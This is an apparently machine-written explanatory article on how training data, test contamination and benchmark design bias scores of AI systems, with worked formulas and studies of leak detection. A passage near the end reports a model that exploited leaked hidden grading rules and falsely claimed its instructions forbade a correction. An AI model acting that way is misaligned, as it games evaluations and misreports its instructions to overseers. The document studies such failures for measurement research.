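# How training data and benchmark design bias measures of machine competence

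## What a test score is taken to show

In machine learning, a program acquires its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Nobody can tell what such a program can do by reading its code, so researchers give it a fixed set of tasks, count its successes and publish the result as a score. Developers cite scores as signs of progress, and buyers and regulators rely on them when deciding what a system is fit for. A score records only how one system answered certain questions under certain conditions, but people nearly always want to conclude more, for instance that the system can read handwriting or reason. Whether the larger conclusion holds depends on the examples the system learned from, what its training rewarded, how the test was designed and which results were published.

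### From training data to a leaderboard

A program that reads handwritten digits is a simple example. It takes a greyscale image and outputs one of ten labels, zero to nine. The builder gathers thousands of images, pays people to label them, and splits the collection in two. The program learns from one part, the training set. The builder keeps the other part, the test set, out of training, and its images are called held-out items.

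The classifier has many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which it uses to compute ten probabilities for each image, one per digit. Training adjusts the parameters to minimise or maximise a quantity called the objective function. For a classifier, this is usually a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, averaged over the training images. For a single image, the penalty is about 0.1 if the correct label gets a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gets 0.1. Training repeatedly changes the parameters to lower the average, and it can do so using any regularity in the training images that lowers the penalty, not only the shapes of the digits.

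The builder needs a second set of images, the test set, because a program with enough parameters can bring the penalty close to zero by storing the training images along with their labels, and it would then be useless on a new image. Hardt (2025) writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that "anything goes on the training set", because models are ranked on the test set.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists its usual parts as a learning problem, a dataset split into training and test data, a metric and a public leaderboard. The paper's example is MNIST, the best-known benchmark for handwritten digits, on which current methods label about 99.87% of the test images correctly. The metric combines the results into one number, here the percentage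 correct. It need not match the objective function, which is what the system is trained to optimize. The digit classifier is trained with a logarithmic penalty but scored on accuracy, which is a small difference. The difference is much larger for language models, because the first and longest stage of their training rewards predicting the next piece of a text, while the benchmark may require a diagnosis or a working program.

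AI researchers began using benchmarks in response to the field's large promises. In 1966, for example, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave some students one summer to build a significant part of a visual system. By the late 1980s DARPA, the American defence research agency that paid for much of the early field, had lost patience with such promises. It adopted what researchers now call the Common Task Framework, in which competitors work on a narrow problem with public training data and are scored on data they have never had. Researchers could use this method to settle whether a technique worked on speech recognition or translation, but nobody designed it to settle whether a machine understands language.

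### Bias and noise

Under certain conditions, a benchmark score estimates how well a model would do on similar items outside the test. Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish the empirical error, which is the average error on the test items, from the expected error, which is the average error the model would make on an unlimited number of new items from the same source. The empirical error is a sound estimate of the expected error if the test data played no part in building the model, the items are independent draws from one unchanging source, and there are enough of them. The American standards institute NIST makes a similar distinction in its 2026 report AI 800-3 between "benchmark accuracy" on a fixed list of questions and "generalized accuracy" on the wider set of similar questions, and warns that the two may differ meaningfully.

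Someone who wants to use the classifier cares about yet another quantity. Suppose a post office wants it for reading postcodes on envelopes. These are the target tasks: the tasks, and the conditions, about which the score is meant to tell us something. Measurement bias is then a difference:

measurement bias = expected benchmark score − success rate on the target tasks under stated conditions

"Expected" means averaged over many repetitions of the test, each with newly drawn items. The conditions must be stated because the second term changes with them. The classifier's success rate on envelopes depends on the camera and the light, and a language model's success rate depends on its prompt, its tools and the time it gets.

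Suppose the classifier's expected test score is 98%, but it reads only 91% of digits correctly on envelopes passing under the sorting machine's camera, where ink is smeared and digits touch. The score's bias is then plus 7 percentage points. Sampling noise is separate from this bias and shrinks as the test grows. With 1,000 test images, the standard error of the score is the square root of 0.98 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 0.44 points, so about 95% of repeated tests would score between 97.1% and 98.9%. With a million images, that range narrows to about 0.03 points either side of 98%, but the bias is still 7 points. Error bars based on sampling noise therefore don't include the bias. The statistical model that NIST applied to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks improves the estimate of generalized accuracy and of its uncertainty, but adding more questions of the same kind cannot reveal how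 far that accuracy is from accuracy in actual use.

The formula can also be divided into two parts. Suppose the classifier would score only 96% on fresh images from the same source as the test set. Then 2 of the 7 points come from a breach of the split between training and test data, perhaps because some test images were included in training. The other 5 come from the difference between the tidy digits in the test set and the digits on envelopes. The bias can also be negative. If the test images were blurrier than any the sorting machine produces, the score would understate the classifier's accuracy on the job.

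### Competence and performance

A success rate on target tasks measures behaviour, but evaluators are often interested in the ability behind it, because only an ability gives grounds for predicting what happens in cases nobody listed. In 1965, Noam Chomsky introduced into linguistics the distinction between performance, which is what a system does on a given occasion under given conditions, and competence, which is the underlying ability that performance is taken as evidence of. A failure can be a slip or a sign of missing knowledge, and the failure alone doesn't show which. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has slipped and still knows the verb, while the same speaker who fails to follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge.

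Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction between performance and competence to machines, drawing on studies of infants and chimpanzees. Babies drop their toys as though they had no idea that things fall. But they stare longer at a puppet stage where an object floats without support than at one where it rests on a surface, which suggests that they know more about falling objects than their clumsy handling of toys shows. Apes may lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the syntax. Because he could sign, this failure is much stronger evidence that he lacked the ability than his not speaking was.

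Firestone asks for the same "species-fair" treatment of computers. Image classifiers of the 2010s labelled certain patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle" with high confidence, and commentators took this as proof that the programs saw nothing the way people do. But the programs had to pick from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone gave people the same patterns and a short list of the same labels, people chose the machine's label more often than chance would predict. Other differences remained under fair treatment, including one that Firestone considers deep. Nine networks of that period learned to tell whether two shapes touched, or whether one enclosed the other, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial.

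Saying that a machine has "knowledge" already assumes a good deal. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines two terms that assume less. Performance is how closely behaviour matches some standard of success, and competence is the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

### How the inference fails in both directions

A simple model from educational testing shows how little a score alone can settle. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that AI evaluations need an explicit theory of capability, includes it among several candidates. If a system has the skills that an item requires, it answers correctly with probability 1 − s, where s is the chance of a slip. If it lacks them, it still answers correctly with probability g, the chance of a lucky or unearned success. For a system with the skills for a share m of the items,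 and the same s and g throughout, this gives

expected score = m(1 − s) + (1 − m)g

A score of 70% can come from a system that has every skill but slips on 30% of items, or from one that has no skill but gets 70% of items right for other reasons.

The second system is realistic. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) gives the example of BERT, a language model from 2018 that scored highly on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy and colleagues found that three simple rules, shortcuts of the kind that raise g, accounted for much of its success. One rule was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premise. BERT scored lower on sentences built so that the rules gave wrong answers.

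Slips have received less attention. Hu and Frank (2024) set out to measure one source of them in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. An auxiliary task demand is a challenge in a test that is unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, putting the numbers of an arithmetic test in a story adds an auxiliary demand, whereas making the numbers larger makes the arithmetic itself harder.

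Hu and Frank tested grammar with pairs of sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In one version, they asked the model which sentence was more correct and had it reply 1 or 2. In the other, they asked no question and gave credit if the model assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. They made a similar comparison for predicting the last word of a passage. For number patterns and trick questions, they compared having the model write out an answer with having it choose among fixed options. They tested 13 openly available base models, which are trained only to predict text, with between 1 and 70 billion parameters.

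The less demanding method generally gave higher scores, and the gap tended to be wider for smaller models. This effect of size on the gap was statistically significant for number patterns (p = 0.009), word prediction (p = 0.005) and, narrowly, grammar (p = 0.046), but not for the trick questions. In the Pythia family of models, the gap shrank little with size in several of the comparisons. One model with 7 billion parameters also showed ability at number patterns and word prediction earlier in training when tested with the easier method, so a researcher who used only the demanding method would have dated those abilities too late.

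It is not entirely clear what the gap consists of. Offering fixed options lowers s, but it also raises g, because a blind choice has a fair chance of being right. The grammar comparison is the cleanest, since both versions involve choosing between two sentences, but it also has the weakest statistical evidence. Hu and Frank also used only one wording for each prompted test, though earlier work by Hu and Levy with three wordings pointed the same way. Whether a demand is auxiliary also depends on the target tasks. Having to answer "1 or 2" biases the score downwards as a measure of whether a model tracks grammar. But the lower score is the right one for predicting how well the model will answer customers who ask which of two sentences is correct, because that task includes answering the question.

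The problem persists with newer tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a base model given a false-belief test, which asks where a character will look for an object that someone has moved. The model cannot reply in the test's format, but the probabilities it assigns to the possible endings may show the relevant competence. Comparisons with people can also mislead when the people get more help. Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to subjects across nested clauses. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback that the models had not. When the prompt included a few worked examples, the models did as well as the people or better.

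Millière and Rathkopf define anthropocentric bias as judging machines by human standards without a good reason. One form, auxiliary oversight, is the assumption that a failure always shows a missing ability. A model that has the ability can still fail because the test makes extra demands, the model does too little computation, or competing processes inside it interfere. The effect of computation appears in an experimental model by Geiping and colleagues, which can repeat part of its internal processing before it answers. Asked what was too big for the mason jars in a sentence about home-made lamps, it favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more. Interference can occur in small networks trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic), which can contain a general method for the sums while memorised answers still cause errors in the output.

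The other form, mechanistic chauvinism, is the assumption that a system lacks real competence if its method is unlike the human one. Millière and Rathkopf hold that a network that has learned a general procedure for addition can add, however strange the procedure. They do not say the same of a giant table of stored sums, because it cannot produce a sum it does not contain.

In *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), Millière objects that researchers excuse people's grammatical errors as slips but expect near-perfect accuracy from a model before crediting it with the same competence.

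An appeal to "ideal conditions" can excuse any failure, because a defender can always blame the test format. But whether an auxiliary demand caused the failure can be tested by removing that demand, leaving the ability in question untouched, and seeing whether performance rises. Nim's teachers removed one such demand, and performance did not rise enough. Until someone runs the corresponding experiment on a model, a failure remains some evidence against the ability, just as a success remains some evidence for it.

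### When does a model have a capability?

Harding and Sharadin try to say exactly what it means to have a capability. Their running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. One correct verdict proves little, so an account of capability has to require reliability. It also has to separate competence from performance, because Kevin should not be said to lack the ability just because he fails in bad light. And if he has memorised which of these particular vases are fakes, or is sorting worn vases from well-kept ones, his perfect record is a coincidence and should not count.

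Harding and Sharadin's definition adapts an old idea from the philosophy of action, that being able to do something means succeeding if one tries. A model is able to do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across many queries when its output is best explained by its being directed at doing X. Background conditions include the wording of the prompt and the method of picking words from the model's probabilities. Harding and Sharadin call being directed at doing X "trying", without supposing that the model has intentions.

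One proposal is to test behaviourally whether a model is attempting a task X. Its output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to X, and stay the same when the change is irrelevant to X. Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" If it is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, but rewording the question to ask for "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. A model instructed "whatever I ask, output 57" also answers the original question correctly, but it fails the test because its answer doesn't change when 23 becomes 24. The evaluator then discards the outputs that were not attempts and measures how often the rest succeed.

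Suppose a model adds any pair of numbers correctly when the question has the form "What is 23 + 34?" but produces nonsense when it has the form "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" The account seems to imply both that the model can add and that there is no evidence it can. Under the definition, the model only has to succeed in some set of conditions, and wording is one of the conditions, so a single good wording is enough. Under the behavioural test, however, the rewording is an irrelevant change that should not affect the answer. Because it does, the correct answers were not attempts at addition, and so they don't show that the model can add.

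A test score can still be misleading when the prompt's wording is fixed, because the prompt can contain the answer. If the template reads "The sum is 57. What is 23 + 34?", with the correct sum filled in each time, a model that only copies will score 100%. An evaluator can detect the copying by changing the stated sum and keeping the two numbers the same, but only if the test allows some changes to the prompt.

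A better solution is to state which wordings the claim covers. Harding and Sharadin limit the changes to those a model could meet where it will be used. On a website where customers choose from a fixed menu and software writes the prompt, the wording never varies, and the model has what they call a deployment-specific ability. The model can probably also add in general. If it gets thousands of unfamiliar sums right in its one good wording, addition is by far the best explanation of those answers, and Harding and Sharadin present the behavioural test as only one way of applying the definition. But the model is unreliable across wordings, so the measurement can still be badly biased. A developer who tests with the one good wording, and quotes the score to people who will phrase their questions as they please, overstates how well the model will work for them.

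On Harding and Sharadin's account, a leaderboard that gives every model the same prompt may compare them unfairly, because a prompt can suit one model and hinder another. They would compare each model under the conditions in which it does best, after excluding prompts that solve the task for it. That is a sensible way to compare abilities, but a buyer who has no time to search for the best prompt may still prefer scores from identical prompts.

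### Construct validity and the "general" benchmark

Benchmarks often claim to measure qualities much less well defined than addition, such as reasoning or language understanding. Psychologists call such a quality a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, describes it as the extent to which a score supports claims about a phenomenon. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the requirement as M ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurement M, together with a set of assumptions A, must imply the inference I. A score on the digit test implies something about how well a model reads envelopes only if we assume that envelopes resemble the test images. Most of the effort in supporting a claim such as "this model can reason" goes into listing the assumptions.

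In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues argued that no benchmark can stand for a general ability such as vision or language as a whole. Their title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that promises everything in the whole wide world. He walks through a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, then opens a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside. A benchmark, they argue, is likewise finite, specific and tied to a context. Its builders chose its contents for particular reasons, often convenience, and those contents define the task. Adding more material would not make the benchmark general.

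Raji and colleagues examine two famous benchmarks. ImageNet is a huge set of labelled photographs that its creators described as an attempt to map the world of objects. They took its categories from 12 branches of an English word database that other people had made for another purpose. About 45% of the images came from the United States, and roughly 1% each from China and India. GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is a suite of English tests. Its builders informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and filtered them largely by licensing, how awkward the file formats were, and how much room for improvement remained. Raji and colleagues accept that a high GLUE score shows that a model does well across those tasks, but they deny that this amounts to understanding language. They argue that benchmarks should stick to concrete, well-scoped tasks, and that broader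 questions call for other methods, such as audits and error analysis.

This argument is forceful because "language understanding" has no definite source to sample from. Nobody has a properly weighted list of all the situations that call for it, so nobody can say whether the tasks in GLUE are a fair sample. The finite number of tasks is not enough to support the argument. The digit test is also finite, but it estimates the error on an endless supply of further digits well because there is a definite source to sample from.

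The best reply is that an ability is defined by its place in a web of expected relations, not by a list of situations. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, takes this view of constructs from the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who set it out in 1955. In the theory that Freiesleben borrows from research on human intelligence, reasoning shows up in narrow tasks such as continuing a number series or solving a syllogism, and it rises and falls to some extent with working memory and other broad abilities. If a set of tests measures reasoning, systems that do well on it should also do well on other reasoning tests that played no part in building it, and their scores should relate to scores for neighbouring abilities in the expected pattern. These predictions are easier to check for models than for people,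 because running the same models on dozens of benchmarks is routine, while testing the same people on dozens of abilities is slow and expensive.

There is some evidence that results on a limited set of benchmarks can help predict how models will do on other kinds of benchmark. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a thesis, takes a large sample of results from a public leaderboard and estimates a few underlying capabilities from the pattern across benchmarks. Those estimates predicted results on benchmarks of a different kind more accurately than scaling-law models, which are the usual tool for extrapolating how models improve.

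Freiesleben still concedes a good deal to Raji and colleagues, accepting that a single dataset's score means very little without a web around it and that a web drawn from human psychology may not fit machines. Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, points out that coaching people for an IQ test raises their scores but makes those scores worse at predicting anything else. Coaching a model for one benchmark should therefore visibly weaken that benchmark's correlations with the rest of the web. But a developer who trains on material resembling all the popular benchmarks could raise every score together, and the web would look intact. Correlations among benchmarks are therefore reassuring only to the extent that the benchmarks don't share the same faults.

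### Where bias enters

Such faults can enter at several points, and the digit classifier has all of them. The training data may contain copies or near-copies of test images, so that the classifier recalls labels instead of working them out. The objective function can also favor the wrong feature. If most of the sevens in the collection came from one scanner that leaves a grey edge, relying on the edge lowers the penalty as much as reading the digit does, and it also raises the test score because the test set comes from the same collection. Faults in test construction, such as neat digits, wrong labels in the answer key or a needlessly awkward answer format, can push the score up or down.

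Selective reporting can turn random noise in test scores into bias. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of an image classifier, each with a true accuracy of 98%, tests them on 1,000 images and publishes only the best result. If their errors are independent, the published score will average about 98.8%.

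## Test questions in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test items, or their equivalents, in a system's training data. The builder of a digit classifier can prevent it by splitting one collection of images into training and test sets. Large language models, however, train on trillions of words from the web, books and code archives, and by then the questions in a popular benchmark have often been online for years. Contamination breaks the split between training and test data, so the score may no longer show even how well the model would do on similar new questions.

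### Copies and equivalents

An exact copy contains the test item word for word, apart from formatting. A semantic duplicate is a training item worded differently from the test item but sufficient to teach its solution. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) gives an example from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises. One exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, turning a list of lists into a single list. The published training data of the language model Olmo 3 contain another function that does the same job, with different variable names and a different method. The benchmark's solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists, while the training example calls itself on each inner list. The two share hardly any text, but a model that has learned to write the training example can do the exercise.

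*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) lists several ways that exact copies of test questions get into training data. A web crawler can pick up the benchmark's own files. Blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups repeat the questions. People who compile question-and-answer pairs for the later stages of training sometimes include material from benchmarks, and some developers add test items on purpose to climb a leaderboard. Copies can also get in by accident, even when developers are careful. The Olmo team had filtered its data, but Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, word for word in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the stage that trains a model by rewarding good answers. The team had reported ZebraLogic scores and has since fixed the error.

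Semantic duplicates can arise without any copying. Programmers flatten nested lists all the time, so a large enough collection of code will contain the exercise in some form. Developers also mass-produce such duplicates when they rephrase existing problems to make more training data. (An agent that looks up the answer online during a test gains a similar advantage, but the fault then lies in the test conditions.)

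### What a leak adds to a score

Suppose that a share L of a benchmark's items leaked into training, that the model always answers those correctly, and that it answers the others at its clean success rate, p. The leaked items add L to the score and the others add (1 − L)p, so

reported score = L + (1 − L)p

If a model's clean rate is p, and it correctly answers every item in the leaked share L, the leak inflates its score by L(1 − p). If the clean rate is 60% and a fifth of the items leaked, the reported score is 68%, which is 8 points too high. If the clean rate is 95%, the same leak adds only 1 point, because the model would have answered most of the leaked items correctly anyway. Unequal leaks can reverse a ranking. A model with a clean rate of 60% and a 30% leak scores 72% and beats an uncontaminated model that scores 70%.

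Outsiders rarely know L, but someone who did could recover the clean rate as (reported score − L)/(1 − L), which for the first example gives (0.68 − 0.20)/0.80, or 60%. In practice, the assumptions behind this formula may not hold. A model can fail on an item it has seen, and if it answers leaked items correctly at some rate q below 100%, the inflation is only L(q − p). Leaked items may be easier or harder than the rest. Training on them may also make the model better at the other items, so its success rate on those would no longer be the clean rate.

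### How researchers look for leaks

To find test questions in the training data, developers mostly search for runs of words or characters that also occur in a test item, then remove the matches. OpenAI searched for shared runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and shared strings of 50 characters for GPT-4. Outsiders can run such a search only if the developer publishes the data. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, searched the training data of OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo series, for problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems. A 15-word run from the middle of the problem turned up for 183 of the 346 problems that were long enough, or 52.9%. Runs of 25 words, which are very unlikely to match by chance, turned up for 77 of 219 problems. In a large collection of general web text, the rates were only 8.1% and 6.8%, so most of the copies were in data gathered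 specially for mathematics.

Overlap searches miss reworded questions, and a match does not show how much the model gained from it. When the training data are secret, some researchers search the web for the questions instead, which is even weaker evidence. Reddy and Karmakar looked up 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and flagged 13.8% as contaminated. They estimated, rather than measured, that this adds about 4 points to scores, by multiplying accuracy by the flagged share and a fixed factor of 0.4. Under their formula the inflation grows as models improve, whereas L(1 − p) shrinks.

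A completion probe checks for test questions in a model's training data without access to that data. The tester gives the model the first part of a question and checks whether it produces the rest. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.6% of them exactly, but almost none of the problems published after its training. To measure how often such probes raise false alarms, Anand tested seven open models on 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The 2026 problems are newer than all seven models, but the models still completed 8.6% of them exactly when given the first 80% of the text, because many AIME problems end in a short request such as "Find m+n", which was all that remained to guess. When given only 40% or 60%, they completed none exactly.

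Many testers also accept near matches, which makes the result depend heavily on how many words are left to guess. On MATH-500, this looser criterion flagged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31.5% of the problems with at most 8 words left, but on 5.5% of those with at least 25. Probes that blank out a single word have the same weakness. Reddy and Karmakar used one, along with a probe that hides a wrong answer option, and flagged an average of 72.5% of the MMLU questions they tested as memorised across six models. They compared the single-word results with picking a word at random from the whole vocabulary, but a good reader can often work out a missing word from the rest of the sentence.

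Completion probes can also miss leaks. Anand tested two models that DeepSeek had made by further training Qwen2.5-Math models on the output of its stronger model, R1. One was built from the model that completed 54.6% of MATH-500, but both showed almost no more recall than unrelated models. They may have lost the wording but kept the benefit of the leak, though the experiment cannot show that.

A fresh replica of the benchmark measures the effect on scores directly. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) made one for GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Human writers produced the 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without using language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that needed a given number of steps. Other people then solved every problem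 without seeing the intended solution, and the team discarded those where the answers disagreed. The team also removed problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

The new problems were a good match for those in GSM8K. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, against 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems, compared with 4.36 new ones.

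Scores fell by up to about 8% on the new problems. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them, while that year's leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic lost little or nothing. Models that gave the GSM8K test text a higher probability tended to drop further, as expected if they had partly memorised it. A contaminated model could still be capable, though. Phi-2 dropped by 6% but solved more than half of the new problems.

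A small drop has more than one explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no sign of a drop, and Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that the company had kept leaked questions out of the training data for that model alone. They suspected that strong models can solve new problems of this kind whether or not they have seen the old ones. The arithmetic above supports this view. If a model can solve 95% of the questions without a leak, leaking half the test adds only 2.5 points, so a strong model's score can be nearly accurate even when much of the test has leaked. A replica also can't detect training on problems written in the style of GSM8K, because that practice would help just as much with GSM1k.

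Replicas can also leak into training data. To test companies' models, the GSM1k team had to send the questions to those companies' servers, and it held a few back in case the questions leaked. Another approach is to keep collecting new material. Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, gather newly published text and measure how well a model predicts it, by adding up −log₂ of the probability that the model gives to each successive piece. The sum is the number of bits an ideal compressor using the model would need to store the text. The test has no questions or answer key to leak, although it measures prediction rather than problem-solving. They warn that even a recently published test can be contaminated. Several problems in AIME 2025, for example, closely resembled problems that were online before the contest.

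### Models that write out the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, November 2026) reports a probe that requires much less guesswork. The probe covered 20 benchmarks and four openly available base models: Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base. A tester normally shows a base model a few solved examples and then the question, and cuts the model off after its answer. Qin and colleagues let the models keep writing. A base model will normally continue in the same format and make up more questions, but some of these models wrote out other questions from the same test set that were not in the prompt.

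When asked to solve problem 66 of HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python problems, the ERNIE model did so and then wrote out problems 67 to 70 in order, each with its description and the benchmark's own solution. It also reproduced a misspelling in the original, "examble".

An item counted as leaked only if the model produced the complete question, all of its answer options or accompanying text, and the reference answer in one generated item. Capitals and spacing could differ, but paraphrases and equivalent answers did not count. For HumanEval, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own program, not just one that worked.

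By this rule, the ERNIE model leaked 96.3% of HumanEval, 85.4% of OpenBookQA (elementary science), 80.1% of GSM8K and 34.6% of GPQA-Main (graduate-level science). The MiMo model reproduced 73.8% of HumanEval but little else. The DeepSeek and Tencent models reproduced 9.1% and 6.7% of HumanEval, and no complete items from OpenBookQA or GPQA-Main.

The rule mostly undercounts leaked questions. HumanEval+ reuses the HumanEval questions with more thorough tests. The ERNIE model reproduced 98.8% of these questions, but only 6.1% count as leaked because the reference solutions also had to match. The rule overcounts on WinoGrande, which consists of paired sentences that differ in one word, so a model trained on one sentence can produce the other even if it was not in the training data. The rule marked between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande as leaked for each of the four models, but Qin and colleagues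 say that these matches are not evidence of a leak.

They then recomputed every score, giving no credit for leaked items but still counting them in the total. The ERNIE model's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first to last among the four models. The MiMo model fell from 80.01 to 75.03, the Tencent model from 79.86 to 78.55 and the DeepSeek model from 77.95 to 76.48. About a third of the Tencent and DeepSeek models' small losses comes from WinoGrande, so that part has nothing to do with leaks.

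### What the corrected score measures

Giving no credit for leaked items assumes that the model would have failed them all if it had never seen them. On GSM8K, this lowers the ERNIE model's score from 91.21% to 17.21%, which can't be an accurate measure of its arithmetic. With 80.1% of the items earning no credit, a perfect model would have scored only 19.9%. Dividing 17.21 by 19.9 shows that the model solved about 86% of the items not shown to have leaked. A similar division shows that it solved about 92% of the leaked ones. The table applies the same arithmetic to the ERNIE model's results on five benchmarks.

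| Benchmark | Items leaked | Reported score | Score with no credit for leaked items | Success on leaked items | Success on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.21% | 17.21% | 92% | 86% |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.60% | 14.20% | 99% | 97% |
| GPQA-Main | 34.6% | 59.15% | 32.81% | 76% | 50% |
| MMLU | 6.9% | 86.94% | 80.57% | 92% | 87% |
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100% | 3.66% | 100% | 100% (six problems) |

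Zero credit for leaked items therefore gives a lower bound on what the model could do without the leak, not an estimate of its competence. The bound becomes less informative as more of a test leaks. If we drop the leaked items from each test instead of marking them wrong, the ERNIE model averages about 84 over the 20 benchmarks, still ahead of the other three. Its fall to last place therefore results from the zero-credit rule. The leak does matter on GPQA-Main, where the ERNIE model's reported score is about 8 points higher than those of the DeepSeek and MiMo models, but its 50% on the unleaked items is level with theirs.

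The 86% score on the 260 or so remaining GSM8K problems may still be too high. A model may have seen a problem in training even if it fails to reproduce it under one kind of prompt, and Qin and colleagues give the same caution about benchmarks where they found no matches. Some of the remaining problems may have been in the training data in different wording. Training on the leaked problems would also have prepared the model for the others, since all the problems are of one kind and the model could write out the leaked problems' worked solutions as well as their answers. However, if the model reproduces short and simple problems more readily, the remaining ones are harder than average and 86% is too low. Researchers would need to test the model on new problems to find out, and even that would not remove the effect of practice on the leaked ones.

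### Hidden grading rules

A leak can also reveal how the grader works. Terminal-Bench gives AI agents tasks on a computer's command line and grades the results with tests that the agents cannot see. In November 2026, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research reported that in 23.3% of attempts, the output of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, included rules that existed only in those hidden tests, presented as part of the model's instructions. They found no such cases with its predecessor, Kimi K3. When they edited a task file to contradict such a rule, the newer model still applied the original rule.

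Qin and colleagues repeated the work on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with one attempt per task and an automatic judge. While solving tasks normally, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so on 1. When the experimenters prompted the models to list the instructions they had received, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated such rules on 34 of 66 tasks and Kimi K3 on 6. One task asked for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale but gave no vocal ranges. Kimi K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden test checks.

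Choral voices have customary ranges, so that example could be a well-informed guess. Guessing is a harder explanation to accept for a task on measuring beta radiation in food. The model considered an extra correction and noted a physical reason for making it, but left it out, claiming that its instructions forbade it. The task contained no such prohibition, and the result passed the hidden test. The contrast between two successive models on the same tasks also points to a leak. Scores alone would be weaker evidence. Kimi K3.1 Pro and a DeepSeek model both do worse on MaxxBench, a set of altered coding tasks, but a model tuned to a familiar kind of task could show the same drop without having seen any test content.

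A leaked rule reveals which of several reasonable results the grader will accept, though the agent must still produce that result. The score therefore overstates how often the agent would satisfy someone whose requirements it had never seen.

### Semantic duplicates and held-out items

Methods that look for a test's exact wording will not find semantic duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues searched for them in a random 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of the data from its later training stages, about 260 gigabytes of text. They converted every passage and every test item into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. Texts with similar embeddings often share only a topic, so the team had a language model judge whether the closest pairs were duplicates. On 190 hand-labelled pairs, the model wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates but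 missed up to 30.4% of one class of real duplicates, so the team's counts of duplicates are probably too low.

Every MBPP exercise had at least one semantic duplicate, and so did 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site. The usual filters removed few of these duplicates. The best single method removed 6.52% of the confirmed CodeForces pairs, and all the methods together removed 10.87%. For MBPP, all the methods together removed 0.57%.

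To find out whether such duplicates raise scores, the team trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates of half the items in a benchmark, then tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles told as stories, accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it rose as much on the items without duplicates as on those with them. Exact copies had the same effect. Training on passages that were only similar to test items left accuracy between 65% and 69%. The simple formula is valid only if a leak leaves success on the other items unchanged, which was not the case here. Even with every duplicated item removed from the test, the measured gain would still have been about 20 points.

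Those models trained on little except duplicates, so the team also tested a more realistic proportion. For MBPP, about 40% of the 0.1% of training passages most similar to a given test item were true duplicates. That is about 4 duplicates per test item in every 10,000 training examples. The team replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 MuSR items. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the other 125 items was 11.4 points higher than after clean training for Olmo 3 and Qwen3.5-9B, and 9.9 points higher for Qwen3-8B.

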